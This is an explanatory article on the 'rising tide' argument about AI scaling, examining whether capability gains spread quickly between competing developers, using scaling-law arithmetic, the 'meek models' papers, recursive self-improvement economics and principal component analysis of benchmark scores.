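# The "rising tide" argument about AI scaling, and how capability gains spread between competing developers

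## The argument and the terms it uses

Developers have made large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, more capable largely by training them with more computation on more data. According to the rising tide argument, this kind of progress improves many abilities together and reaches every serious developer within a short time, so nobody stays far ahead for long. This matters for business because a company with a short lead has little time to earn back what it spent, and for safety because a company with rivals close behind has a reason not to slow down.

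The argument consists of four claims:

1. More scale improves many abilities at once.
2. The inputs and methods for scaling are available to many developers.
3. Followers therefore reach a given level of capability soon after the leader.
4. Leads are therefore short, with consequences for competition and for what developers spend on safety.

Claims 3 and 4 do not follow automatically from the claims before them. A developer can know a method but lack the chips to use it, and a leader can stay ahead for years even if competitors match each of its achievements within months.

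### Scale, methods and how people measure them

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts its training data well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to its training compute, its number of parameters and the amount of data. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces one such result from OpenAI, in which a single trend held as training compute grew by a factor of ten billion, from a small prototype to GPT-4. According to the same paper, the designs of OpenAI's early models up to GPT-3 hardly differed, and the innovations were almost entirely in the engineering of large computing systems. That observation supports claim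 2 as much as claim 1, because if money and engineering produce most of the improvement, a rival with money and engineers can produce it too.

Scaling laws, however, summarise observations and are not laws of nature, as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) points out. Researchers have also found cases of "inverse scaling", in which larger models do worse, though some of these trends reverse at still larger scale. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) introduced the term "smooth general capability scaling" for the steady improvement on broad data, but warned that it does not imply smooth improvement on any particular task. Claim 1 is therefore about averages over many tasks.

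To measure abilities more directly, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. To address this, Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its staff estimate how hard each benchmark is by comparing models that have taken several of them, and models score higher by doing well on the harder ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored about 154 in one of Epoch AI's tables, with an uncertainty interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so a difference of two or three points between rivals may mean nothing. The index also assumes that a single number can represent many abilities, which is close to claim 1, so it is better suited to comparing developers than to testing whether abilities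 rise together.

The methods in claim 2 are those that raise algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that every nine months between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition benchmark of labelled photographs. Chips also became cheaper, and the cost of training a model to that accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data, and it allows old and new training runs to be compared.

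Methods spread between developers in several ways. Researchers talk, change employers and reproduce published results. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and some practise distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Chips spread less easily. In 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, did together. Claim 2 is therefore much more plausible for methods than for inputs, and much of the disagreement about claims 3 and 4 is over whether methods or inputs matter more.

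### Rising levels and closing gaps

"Everyone catches up" can mean two things. On the weak reading, every developer's capability rises, so followers soon reach any level the leader has reached. On the strong reading, the gap in capability between leader and follower, measured at the same date, gets smaller.

Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to a capability score. The leader trains with 10^26 FLOP and scores 60. The follower trains with a tenth of that and scores 50. Over the next year, both developers learn better algorithms that make each operation ten times as effective. Each gains 10 points without spending more on compute.

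| | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| A year later, if both gain equally | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| A year later, if the follower gains more | 70 | 65 | 5 |

In the middle row, the follower has reached the score the leader had a year earlier. The lag, or the time between the two developers reaching the same level, is one year, and a customer who needs a score of 60 now has two suppliers instead of one. But the gap between their scores has not changed. Epoch AI makes the same point about compute, where a trick that helps both sides equally leaves a ten-fold gap unchanged. Only the bottom row, where the follower gains 15 points and the leader gains 10, fits the strong reading.

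The example also shows why lags are unreliable evidence. When both developers advance at the same steady rate, the lag equals the gap divided by that rate. If both made the same progress in six months instead of a year, the lag would fall to six months, although the follower would still be 10 points behind. A shrinking lag can therefore mean either that the follower is catching up with the leader or that the whole field has sped up.

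Pilz and colleagues are the clearest proponents of the weak reading. They say rising efficiency has an "access effect", which makes a given capability affordable to more developers, and a "performance effect", which lets every developer, including the leader, get more capability from the same budget. If all developers share the efficiency gains, capabilities spread while the largest spenders keep discovering new ones first. Shayne Longpre of MIT told Fast Company Middle East that he expects much the same. He thinks "the floor is rising" as cheap models improve, and that users will still turn to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for important skilled work.

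The strong reading also has named defenders. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that each increase in compute adds less capability than the last, so models with small budgets approach the performance of the best. Their reasoning does not depend on shared compute. They argue that even a company that scales exponentially faster than its rivals will eventually have little advantage. A year later, all three and two other colleagues found that the answer depends on the metric. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), the gap shrinks on validation loss (prediction error on text held back from training), but on other metrics the frontier models extend their lead forever. Testing the strong reading therefore requires defining capability first.

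Claim 4 means different things on the two readings. If the gap stays constant and the lag is short, the leader soon loses its monopoly on any particular capability but keeps first place. If the gap closes, first place becomes worth little. Claim 4 may also be wrong on either reading, because leaders can use their own models to speed up their research. Epoch AI expects that this could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays fixed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that such self-improvement could make the United States' lead over China permanent. The researcher Parker Whitfill, who reports that argument in a short forum post, doubts that self-improvement favours today's leading developers in this way.

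### The phrase and the "no moat" memo

Writers on AI have used the proverb "a rising tide lifts all boats" to mean different things. In *Integrated AI*, Alan D. Thompson (2021) called OpenAI's GPT-3 "the rising tide lifting all boats". Thompson, who had worked with exceptionally gifted children, expected AI to raise people at every level of intelligence to the performance of prodigies. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the image on a Deloitte podcast to describe the slow success of the connectionist school, the researchers who bet on neural networks.

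*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase most carefully, applying it to work. Experienced workers graded the answers of 41 language models to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based job task. The study tested whether models go suddenly from failure to success on one narrow band of tasks after another (crashing waves) or improve gradually on nearly all of them (a rising tide). The results fit a rising tide better. The success rate fell only about 6.6 percentage points, from an average of 60%, for tasks that took people ten times as long, and newer models improved about equally on short and long tasks.

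This is evidence about the breadth of progress, not about how quickly one developer follows another. It also complicates claim 1. When Mertens and colleagues compared models by size instead of by age, the advantage of large models shrank as tasks got longer. Broad gains came with newer models more than with bigger ones, although a newer model of the same size may well have been trained with more compute.

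The version about developers has no canonical text. Its parts come from several authors, most of whom never used the phrase. The best-known early statement of claim 3 is a memo by Luke Sernau, a Google engineer. Love, Metz and Alba (2023) reported in *‘We have no secret sauce’* that he posted it on an internal Google system in early April 2023 and that colleagues shared it thousands of times. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published the text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, where Patel and Ahmad (2023) added that they did not agree with it. The word "moat", which Fortune (2023) attributed to the investor Warren Buffett, refers to a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors.

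Sernau thought that Google and OpenAI were watching each other while open-source developers overtook both. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked in March. Within weeks, hobbyists and university groups had adapted it using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique that stores the changes to a model compactly and lowers the cost of adapting it to about $100. Sernau cited Koala, a Berkeley model whose answers users rated at least as good as ChatGPT's more than half the time. He thought secrecy was unlikely to help, because researchers kept taking their knowledge to other companies. He also doubted that customers would pay for a restricted model when a comparable one was free.

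The memo therefore contains claims 2, 3 and part of 4, but not claim 1. Sernau expected followers to catch up because small models can be improved quickly and cheaply; giant models, he wrote, were "slowing us down". His evidence did not fully support his conclusion. Preferences between chatbot replies are a poor measure of performance on hard tasks, and Vicuna, one of his main examples, depended on two leaders, because it was Meta's model further trained on conversations with ChatGPT. He predicted that open-source alternatives would eventually eclipse OpenAI. Three years later Epoch AI described open models as following the frontier at a roughly constant lag, which fits the weak reading but not his forecast.

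### What people conclude about safety

People have drawn different conclusions from the premise that leads are short. One is that restraint by a single developer achieves little, because others will soon build whatever it declines to build. Sernau made a version of this argument in 2023, saying that control over the use of closed models was "a fiction" when anyone could get an open one. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a similar reason when the company loosened its safety commitments in February 2026. He told TIME, in remarks quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

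The strength of this reasoning depends on why the followers are close behind. If they would reach the same capabilities at about the same time on their own, a pause by the leader changes little. If they are close because they copy the leader's methods and train on its models' outputs, a pause slows them too, because it leaves them less to copy. Claim 2 covers both cases, so anyone who argues that restraint is futile because leads are short also has to say which case holds.

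Others conclude that short leads reduce safety investment, meaning the money, staff and compute that a developer devotes to making its systems safe, and the delay it accepts to do so. Anthropic made a related argument in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company added that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic was concerned about a careful developer dropping out, whereas the pressure from short leads would also affect a developer that stays in and cuts its precautions to keep up.

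Anthropic also concluded that careful developers should stay at the frontier. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company holds that falling behind would itself be bad for safety, and a reason it gives in the policy is that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. But staying at the frontier exposes a developer to the squeeze, the pressure that makes safety spending hard to sustain. Anthropic's conclusion is also hard to combine with the view that restraint is futile, because if a leader's choices hardly matter, it is less clear why a careful leader is worth having. Pilz and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two. The largest spenders are likely to reach each dangerous capability first, so what they do before others reach it can matter a great deal, even if they cannot prevent its spread.

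The remaining conclusion is that society has little time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, an early post in a newsletter that happens to be called *Rising Tide*, Helen Toner rejects the hope of keeping dangerous capabilities in a few hands and proposes making the most of "adaptation buffers". The summary accompanying *Helen Toner*, an interview with her on The Cognitive Revolution, defines an adaptation buffer as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. This can be considerably longer than the lag between two leading developers, because most people may still lack access to a capability after a second well-funded company has developed it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes how such time might be used to avoid, defend against and remedy harmful uses, with examples that include election manipulation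 and cyberterrorism. This conclusion needs only the weak reading, because defenders have to be ready when a dangerous capability becomes widely available, whether or not the leader has something stronger by then.

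## Theory: does shared progress close the gap between developers?

The gap between the leader's score of 60 and the follower's 50 stayed at 10 points because every tenfold increase in effective compute added 10 points, however much compute a developer already had. Theories about the spread of AI capabilities disagree mainly about that assumption. If it holds, a better method raises both developers' scores equally, but if each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, the same method helps the follower more.

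### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues divide the path from money to capability into two steps. Hardware price performance determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much performance those operations produce. They use "performance" to mean something directly measurable, such as a model's error on test data. Together, the two steps give performance as a function of investment, p = f(i). Performance improves over time at every level of investment, so next year's curve lies above and to the left of this year's.

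The leftward shift is the access effect and the upward shift is the performance effect. Both come from the same movement of the curve, so a discovery that lowers the cost of building last year's best model also improves next year's.

The paper illustrates this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, whose spending all stays constant. A useful ability, "Capability X", appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. At first nobody can build such a model. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches that level first, and it has little competition or even a monopoly until the company catches up. The individual gets there last, and by then the large investor has reached a much higher level.

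In this model, performance rises with investment at every date, so the biggest spender always has the best AI system. How far ahead it is depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose new methods multiply everyone's effective compute by k, and the leader has r times as much compute as the follower.

- If capability is proportional to the logarithm of compute, the gap is proportional to log r. The factor k cancels out, and the gap never changes.
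- If the measure is an error that falls as compute to the power −α, the gap is proportional to k^(−α), so it shrinks whenever methods improve. With α = 0.155, a value that Gundlach and colleagues use, every tenfold improvement removes 30% of the gap.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses the logarithmic form. In its main estimates, better algorithms raise the whole line by the same amount, so every budget gains equally. But this is a modelling choice, and the paper also considers that better algorithms might make the line steeper, so that large budgets gain more than small ones.

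### When gains are not equal

Pilz and colleagues list several exceptions to their simple model. One is a performance ceiling. The leader reaches it first and can't improve further, so followers catch up as training gets cheaper. Programs could recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a richer developer had almost nothing left to gain. A ceiling can also be practical. A voice-controlled device that only needs to understand a fixed set of commands gets no better when its model learns rare words.

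A leader may keep its position even then, through winner-takes-all effects. It can build its model into products that customers already use, which makes switching harder, or use early profits to reach a scale at which it can undercut smaller rivals. Because these effects protect its market share, a leader can remain dominant after losing its technical advantage. In zero-sum competition, such as trading or litigation, it still needs an advantage, but a small one can be enough, since a slightly faster trader can take most of the profit.

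Spending has also risen over time, though the model holds it constant. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on compute for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 three years later. When the leader increases its budget faster than the follower, r grows, and so does any gap measured on a logarithmic scale.

Developers also differ in their access to new methods. Large companies can hire many of the best researchers, and they have become more secretive. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. Google, Amazon and Meta also design their own chips, which their internal teams probably get earlier and more cheaply than outsiders do. When an advance stays inside one company, that company gets the performance effect, but no other developer gets the access effect.

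Even a published method may help developers unequally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the design on which current language models are based, and small LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The benefit of the new design grew with scale, whereas a group of later refinements gave roughly the same benefit at every size tested. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large budgets more than those with small ones.

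The largest models in those experiments had about 29 million parameters, so applying the conclusion to modern systems requires a long extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted formulas to historical models instead of running new experiments, found that changes in the steepness of scaling had contributed little. The disagreement matters much more when comparing a large company with a hobbyist than when comparing close rivals. Even if one rival has ten times the compute of the other, both are far above the scale at which the transformer became the better choice.

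### How long the follower takes

Pilz and colleagues do not say how many months a follower needs. A short calculation, which is not theirs, gives an answer for the simplest case. Let the leader's effective compute today be C and the follower's C/r, and let both grow by a factor of g each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after τ years, where

(C/r) · g^τ = C, so τ = ln r / ln g.

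With illustrative inputs of r = 10 and g = 15, the lag is 2.30/2.71 = 0.85 years, or about ten months. If the follower then cuts the ratio to 3.3 by buying more chips or learning a method that only the leader had, the lag drops to 1.20/2.71 = 0.44 years, or about five months.

Here too, the lag depends on the speed of the field as well as on the follower's strength. If the ratio were still ten but growth were only fivefold a year, the lag would be 17 months instead of ten. A measured lag of six months implies that the leader has 3.9 times the follower's effective compute if g is 15, but only 2.2 times if g is 5. Interpreting the lags that researchers have measured between developers therefore requires an estimate of the field's speed.

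The formula also assumes smooth growth. Pilz and colleagues point out that algorithmic improvement usually comes as separate innovations, so a real follower may make no progress for months and then improve suddenly. The formula further assumes that both developers grow at the same rate. If the leader grows faster, r and the lag both increase every year.

### The "meek models" argument

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues argue that the gap will close even in that last case, where the leader grows faster than its follower indefinitely. They compare a leader that raises its spending exponentially with a "meek" developer that spends the same modest sum every year. This is a hard test for the follower, because its only gains come from progress that the whole field shares.

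They measure capability by loss on the next token (a word or part of a word) of ordinary text, so lower is better. Their formula, with coefficients from earlier work on scaling laws, is

L = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is effective training compute. The 1.7 is a floor, because human text is partly unpredictable and no amount of compute changes that. Each further tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of what remains above the floor, so the reductions get smaller in absolute terms.

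Effective compute grows through better hardware, better algorithms and higher spending. Each year, hardware provides 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. Both developers receive these gains, which together multiply effective compute per dollar by 3.92. The leader also increases its spending 3.57-fold each year, a figure that Gundlach and colleagues get by dividing the historical fivefold annual growth of training compute by the hardware factor. The leader's effective compute therefore grows about 14-fold a year.

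If both start with effective compute C₀, the difference in loss after t years is

ΔL = 1070 · [(3.92^t · C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t · C₀)^(−0.155)].

Their example starts with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. Putting that in gives

ΔL = 0.85 · (e^(−0.212t) − e^(−0.409t)).

The first exponential belongs to the follower and the second to the leader. At the start they are equal and the difference is zero. The leader's term then falls faster, which opens a gap, but it soon has little left to lose. The gap is largest when the two terms are falling at the same absolute speed, which happens at

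t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 · ln 3.57) = 3.3 years.

The numbers in this table come from working through the formula:

| Years from the start | Leader's spending relative to follower's | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 2 | 13× | 2.26 | 2.08 | 0.18 |
| 3.3 | about 70× | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580× | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | about 340,000× | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

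After ten years the leader spends about $340 million on a training run and the follower still spends $1,000, but the performance gap between them is less than half its peak. The leader is by then only 0.01 above the floor, so nearly all of the remaining gap is the follower's distance from the floor, which shared progress halves every 3.3 years.

The timing of the gap's peak depends only on the growth factors and the exponent, not on the starting budget. The exponent has a large effect on this timing. With a value of 0.057, from an earlier scaling law, the peak comes after about a decade. Gundlach and colleagues found that the loss difference would hardly change even if the leader's investment stopped growing after five years.

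The same figures imply that the follower's lag in time grows even as the gap in loss closes. The follower needs 1.93 years to make the progress the leader makes in one, so it reaches the leader's year-five level after 9.7 years, and the lag grows by about eleven months a year. On a scale where each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points, the gap would also grow, by 5.5 points a year. The strong reading of the rising tide argument can therefore be true for loss but false for a logarithmic index, even when comparing the same two companies at the same time.

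No leader can sustain this growth for very long. Another ten years of it would raise the leader's budget from $340 million to over $100 trillion, roughly the whole world's annual output. Fogelson and colleagues note that continued scaling requires revenue to keep up with spending, and that the compute gap may shrink if it doesn't. But if the leader merely stops increasing its budget, both developers' compute grows at the shared rate and r stays the same. The ratio falls only if the follower increases its spending faster than the leader or gets more out of what it spends.

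### The evidence on training budgets

Gundlach and colleagues found convergence at a fixed price of use in data from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares commercially available models. The best models at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come close to the best models at any price on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. High performance is therefore becoming affordable to users. But rich developers can sell cheap models too, so the result doesn't show whether poorer developers can produce that performance themselves.

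Their main model is about training budgets, and they called the data on these inconclusive. They did not know how much compute most models had used, so they substituted the number of parameters. This is a rough measure because developers can train a small model for unusually long or distil it from a larger one. Also, only open models have published parameter counts. To the extent that the data showed a trend, the performance difference between models was constant or growing.

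The timing also fitted poorly. Models with seven billion parameters were near the state of the art around 2023, so the theory predicted the largest gap around 2027. The largest observed gap on MMLU-Pro came in 2023 and 2024. That peak may have been noise, but it doesn't support the curve.

### Whether a small difference in loss matters

An older example shows how much the apparent gain from spending depends on the unit of measurement. In a 2023 report for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn estimated how often AI-generated computer programs would succeed at different computing budgets. Going from $10 million to $100 million raised the pass rate from about 65% to 75%. A billion dollars would raise it to only about 80%, and a trillion to 90%. Measured by pass rate, the returns diminish sharply, which suggests that a rich developer would gain little from its last $999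 billion. But the trillion-dollar model would fail half as often as the billion-dollar one, which matters to someone who has to repair the failures. Lohn also noted that users had already beaten these pass rates by applying existing models more inventively.

Fogelson and colleagues proved a theorem about when the gap closes. They call a metric "meek" if the difference between a fast-growing and a slower-growing developer eventually goes to zero, and "mighty" if it does not. Every metric with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, is meek because both developers end up at the limit. A metric without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), provided its growth is reasonably regular. Very few useful metrics grow that slowly. The logarithm of compute grows faster, so an index that is linear in it is mighty.

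The length of task that a model can complete is also mighty, even though it depends on the error rate, which is meek. If a model fails at each step with probability ε, it completes a task of n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n, so the longest task it can complete half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step can manage 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time can manage 693, though their scores on a test of single steps would differ by less than one percentage point.

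*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the same derivation, assuming that step accuracy stays constant and that any mistake ruins the task. Its experiments show that neither assumption holds for real models, because their accuracy changes during a long task and they sometimes correct their own errors. The exact numbers are therefore unreliable, but small differences in accuracy can still lead to large differences in what a model can finish.

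In the meek-models example, if a model's error at each step is proportional to its loss above the floor, the leader can complete tasks 1.9 times as long as the follower's when the loss gap is widest. After ten years, the loss gap has fallen by more than half, but the leader can complete tasks seven times as long as the follower's. The leader's advantage therefore grows for an employer who wants to hand over a month's work, even as it shrinks for one who wants short answers checked one at a time.

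When Gundlach and colleagues modelled tasks that require several correct benchmark answers in a row, the leader kept its advantage for longer as the number of answers grew. They still expected the advantage to disappear eventually, because the score for any fixed number of answers has a limit. But the gap could stay open if users' demands grow along with the models, for example if people who can delegate a day of work start delegating longer tasks.

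They also asked how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. The amount is inversely proportional to the difference in loss. It is about 13 tokens at the peak difference of 0.20, and about 30 tokens at 0.09, the difference after ten years of convergence. A person would need much more text, but 30 tokens is only a sentence or two, so it sounds premature to call that gap "little advantage".

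Another difficulty is that a small lead can decide direct competition. In chess, Go and several simpler games, playing strength keeps rising with compute, and a slightly stronger player can win most of the games. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the value of extra strength depends on the opponent. A cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger program is useful only against opponents who also have one. When a contract goes to whichever model performs best, the leading developer can win it every time, even if its advantage is approaching zero.

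The loss formula may also stop applying. It describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and the gap closes because there is only so much in that text to learn. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and synthetic data, which other models generate. Neither has an obvious limit at the level of human writing. Gundlach and colleagues accept that such techniques may let models learn new kinds of skill, and are uncertain whether their result holds there. A large part of recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from this kind of training, so the result may not hold for much of what developers now compete over.

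A narrower result still holds. If some progress is shared, followers with modest budgets should eventually become good enough at any fixed task with a clear standard of success. This includes some dangerous tasks, and Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a model that reliably guides a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, where most of the harm comes from reaching that level of ability and further improvement adds little. They also warn that the gap on a meek metric widens at first and may take a long time to close.

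### AI systems that help to build their successors

All of these models assume that algorithmic progress arrives from outside at a given rate. That assumption fails if a leading developer uses its own AI systems to speed up its research, a possibility that Pilz and colleagues mention only in a footnote.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine when such a loop would keep itself going. Better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models find better algorithms. Against this, good ideas get harder to find. They express each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates without any additional people or chips if

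E = (effect of existing algorithms on new discoveries) + (effect of capability on discoveries × effect of algorithms on capability) > 1.

The first term is well below 1 in the industries economists have studied, which is why those industries need ever more researchers to maintain steady progress. The second term is the loop that AI adds.

The loop can sustain an acceleration only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual effect since the introduction of coding agents is about 9% per point, which is below that threshold. They base this estimate on reports of how much AI tools speed up engineers. They call the calculation rough and say the effect has been growing, so they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

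Their paper is about AI progress as a whole, but its condition for runaway progress, that E is above 1, can also be applied to two rivals that have the same staff and compute and keep all their discoveries secret. If E is above 1, the developer in front improves faster in proportion to its current level, so its lead grows. If E is below 1, the developer behind improves faster in proportion, and the lead shrinks.

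Even when the feedback loop is too weak to make AI research self-sustaining, AI assistance can widen a lead if the leader has more staff and chips. Suppose the elasticities are constant and the leader's additional staff and chips would double its rate of discovery at any given level of algorithmic efficiency. If both developers' inputs grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their algorithmic efficiencies eventually settles at 2^(1/(1 − E)), which is 4 when E is 0.5 and 32 when E is 0.8.

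If the 9% estimate applied to differences between companies as well as to changes over time, which nobody has shown, a developer five index points ahead of a rival would have research staff about 54% more productive. This advantage would last only while the developer kept the better model to itself. Once it sells access, the rival's engineers can use the model too and get the same productivity gain. A leader that reserves its best system for internal research keeps the advantage but gives up the revenue.

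The loop could also weaken if AI systems lack the judgement to choose good research questions, which would leave human researchers as the limit, or if there is too little data or compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues treat these as reasons why an acceleration might fade, but not all of them would help the follower. If experiments become the scarce input, the developer with the most chips can run the most of them. A shortage of human judgement would be better for a small company with a few excellent researchers.

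Faster research also may not give the leader a better product. Models might become very good at optimising training code without improving equally at law, medicine or management. Cunningham and colleagues describe this possibility as an acceleration in "narrow" capabilities only. To judge how strong the loop is, they ask AI companies to share how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the company, how they divide their research budget between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

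## Benchmark statistics: does scale improve many abilities at once?

Claim 1 holds that more scale improves many abilities at once. An AI system that got better at writing training code without improving at law or medicine would be an exception. If abilities rise together, a follower that scales up gets all of them; otherwise, it may match the leader at one kind of task and stay far behind at another. Researchers have studied this using large tables of benchmark scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

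### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds a few weighted sums of the benchmark scores that account for most of the differences between models. An invented table with four models and three benchmarks shows how it works.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
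| D | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80 |

The average on each benchmark is 50. The squared distances of all the scores from 50 add up to 6,800, which is the total variation. The first principal component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of this variation as possible. In this table it gives all three benchmarks the same positive weight, so it ranks the models by their averages. If we replace every score with its model's average, the squared errors add up to 800, so the first component accounts for 6,000 of the 6,800, or 88%.

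The second component must be uncorrelated with the first and account for as much of the remaining variance as possible. Here it is the mathematics score minus the coding score. Models A and D score 20 points higher in mathematics than in coding, and B and C score 20 points higher in coding. This component accounts for all of the remaining 12%, because the reading score is always halfway between the other two.

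When all the weights in the first component are positive, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Researchers often call such a component "general capability", but that name is an interpretation. The calculation only measures how scores vary together and doesn't identify the cause.

The percentages also need a baseline. With five benchmarks, the first component explains at least a fifth of the variance even if the benchmarks have nothing in common, and more than that by chance when there are few models. Researchers therefore often run a "parallel analysis", in which they compare the components with those from random data with the same number of models and benchmarks, and keep only the ones that explain clearly more variance than their random counterparts.

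### How closely real scores move together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses the data behind the ECI. It covers benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. Where a model had several reasoning settings, the author used its best result. He filled in each missing score with an estimate from the five nearest neighbours, giving more weight to the closer ones.

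The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even. Among the benchmarks that accounted for most of the total weight, they ranged from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems) to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

Most of the remaining components were no larger than noise, but the second was borderline. It gave positive weights to agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps on its own, for example to operate a computer, and negative weights to benchmarks of vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI, so the author named it "Claudiness". He thought Anthropic was probably making its models this way on purpose.

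Filling gaps with estimates may make a table look more orderly than it is, because each estimate follows the pattern of the existing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, checked for this in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks with only 23% of the cells filled. They hid some of the known scores and predicted them from the others, and the predictions were most accurate with two factors. In smaller tables with no gaps, the first component accounted for between 78% of the variance (11 models on seven benchmarks) and 90% (42 models on four). Gap-filling can't explain those figures, although a benchmark that dozens of developers report is probably not typical.

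All 133 benchmarks had the same sign on the first factor. The second factor again had several Claude models near one end, but it put coding and long documents on one side and competition mathematics and agentic web search on the other, whereas Epoch AI's second component put agentic tasks and mathematics on opposite sides. Researchers agree much more on the first component than on later ones.

Rank correlation is a simpler statistic that needs no gap-filling. It is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Epoch AI calculated it for every pair of benchmarks in a set where each pair had at least five models in common. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as coding and mathematics. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore typically predicts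 its rank in other categories almost as well as in the same category.

### The effect of pooling models from different years

These correlations partly reflect the passage of time. Epoch AI points out that when models are released years apart, almost any benchmark will rank them in a similar order. Its example is the time-horizon measure from the organisation METR, which tracks how long a task AI systems can complete. The measure covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and any test would put those two in the same order.

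The invented table shows how large the effect can be. Suppose models A and B came out in 2023 and C and D in 2025. Across all four, the ordinary correlation between mathematics and coding is 0.67. But A and B have the same mathematics score and differ only in coding and reading, while C and D have the same coding score. Subtracting each year's average reduces the correlation to zero and the first component's share from 88% to 60%.

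The pooled correlation confirms that newer models are better at nearly everything. The correlation within a year matters more for claims 3 and 4, because it shows whether a developer that is ahead of its rivals in one field is also ahead in others.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separated the two. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five of his main benchmarks: a broad knowledge test, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and GPQA Diamond. He then removed the part of each score that a model's release date predicted, and also analysed models from single periods.

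| Models | Number | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| All, pooled | 19 | 90% |
| All, with the time trend removed | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

After Krakauer removed the time trend, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, though their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71. The trend therefore accounts for only part of the common factor. The remaining correlations are good evidence that models released at about the same time also differ in some general way.

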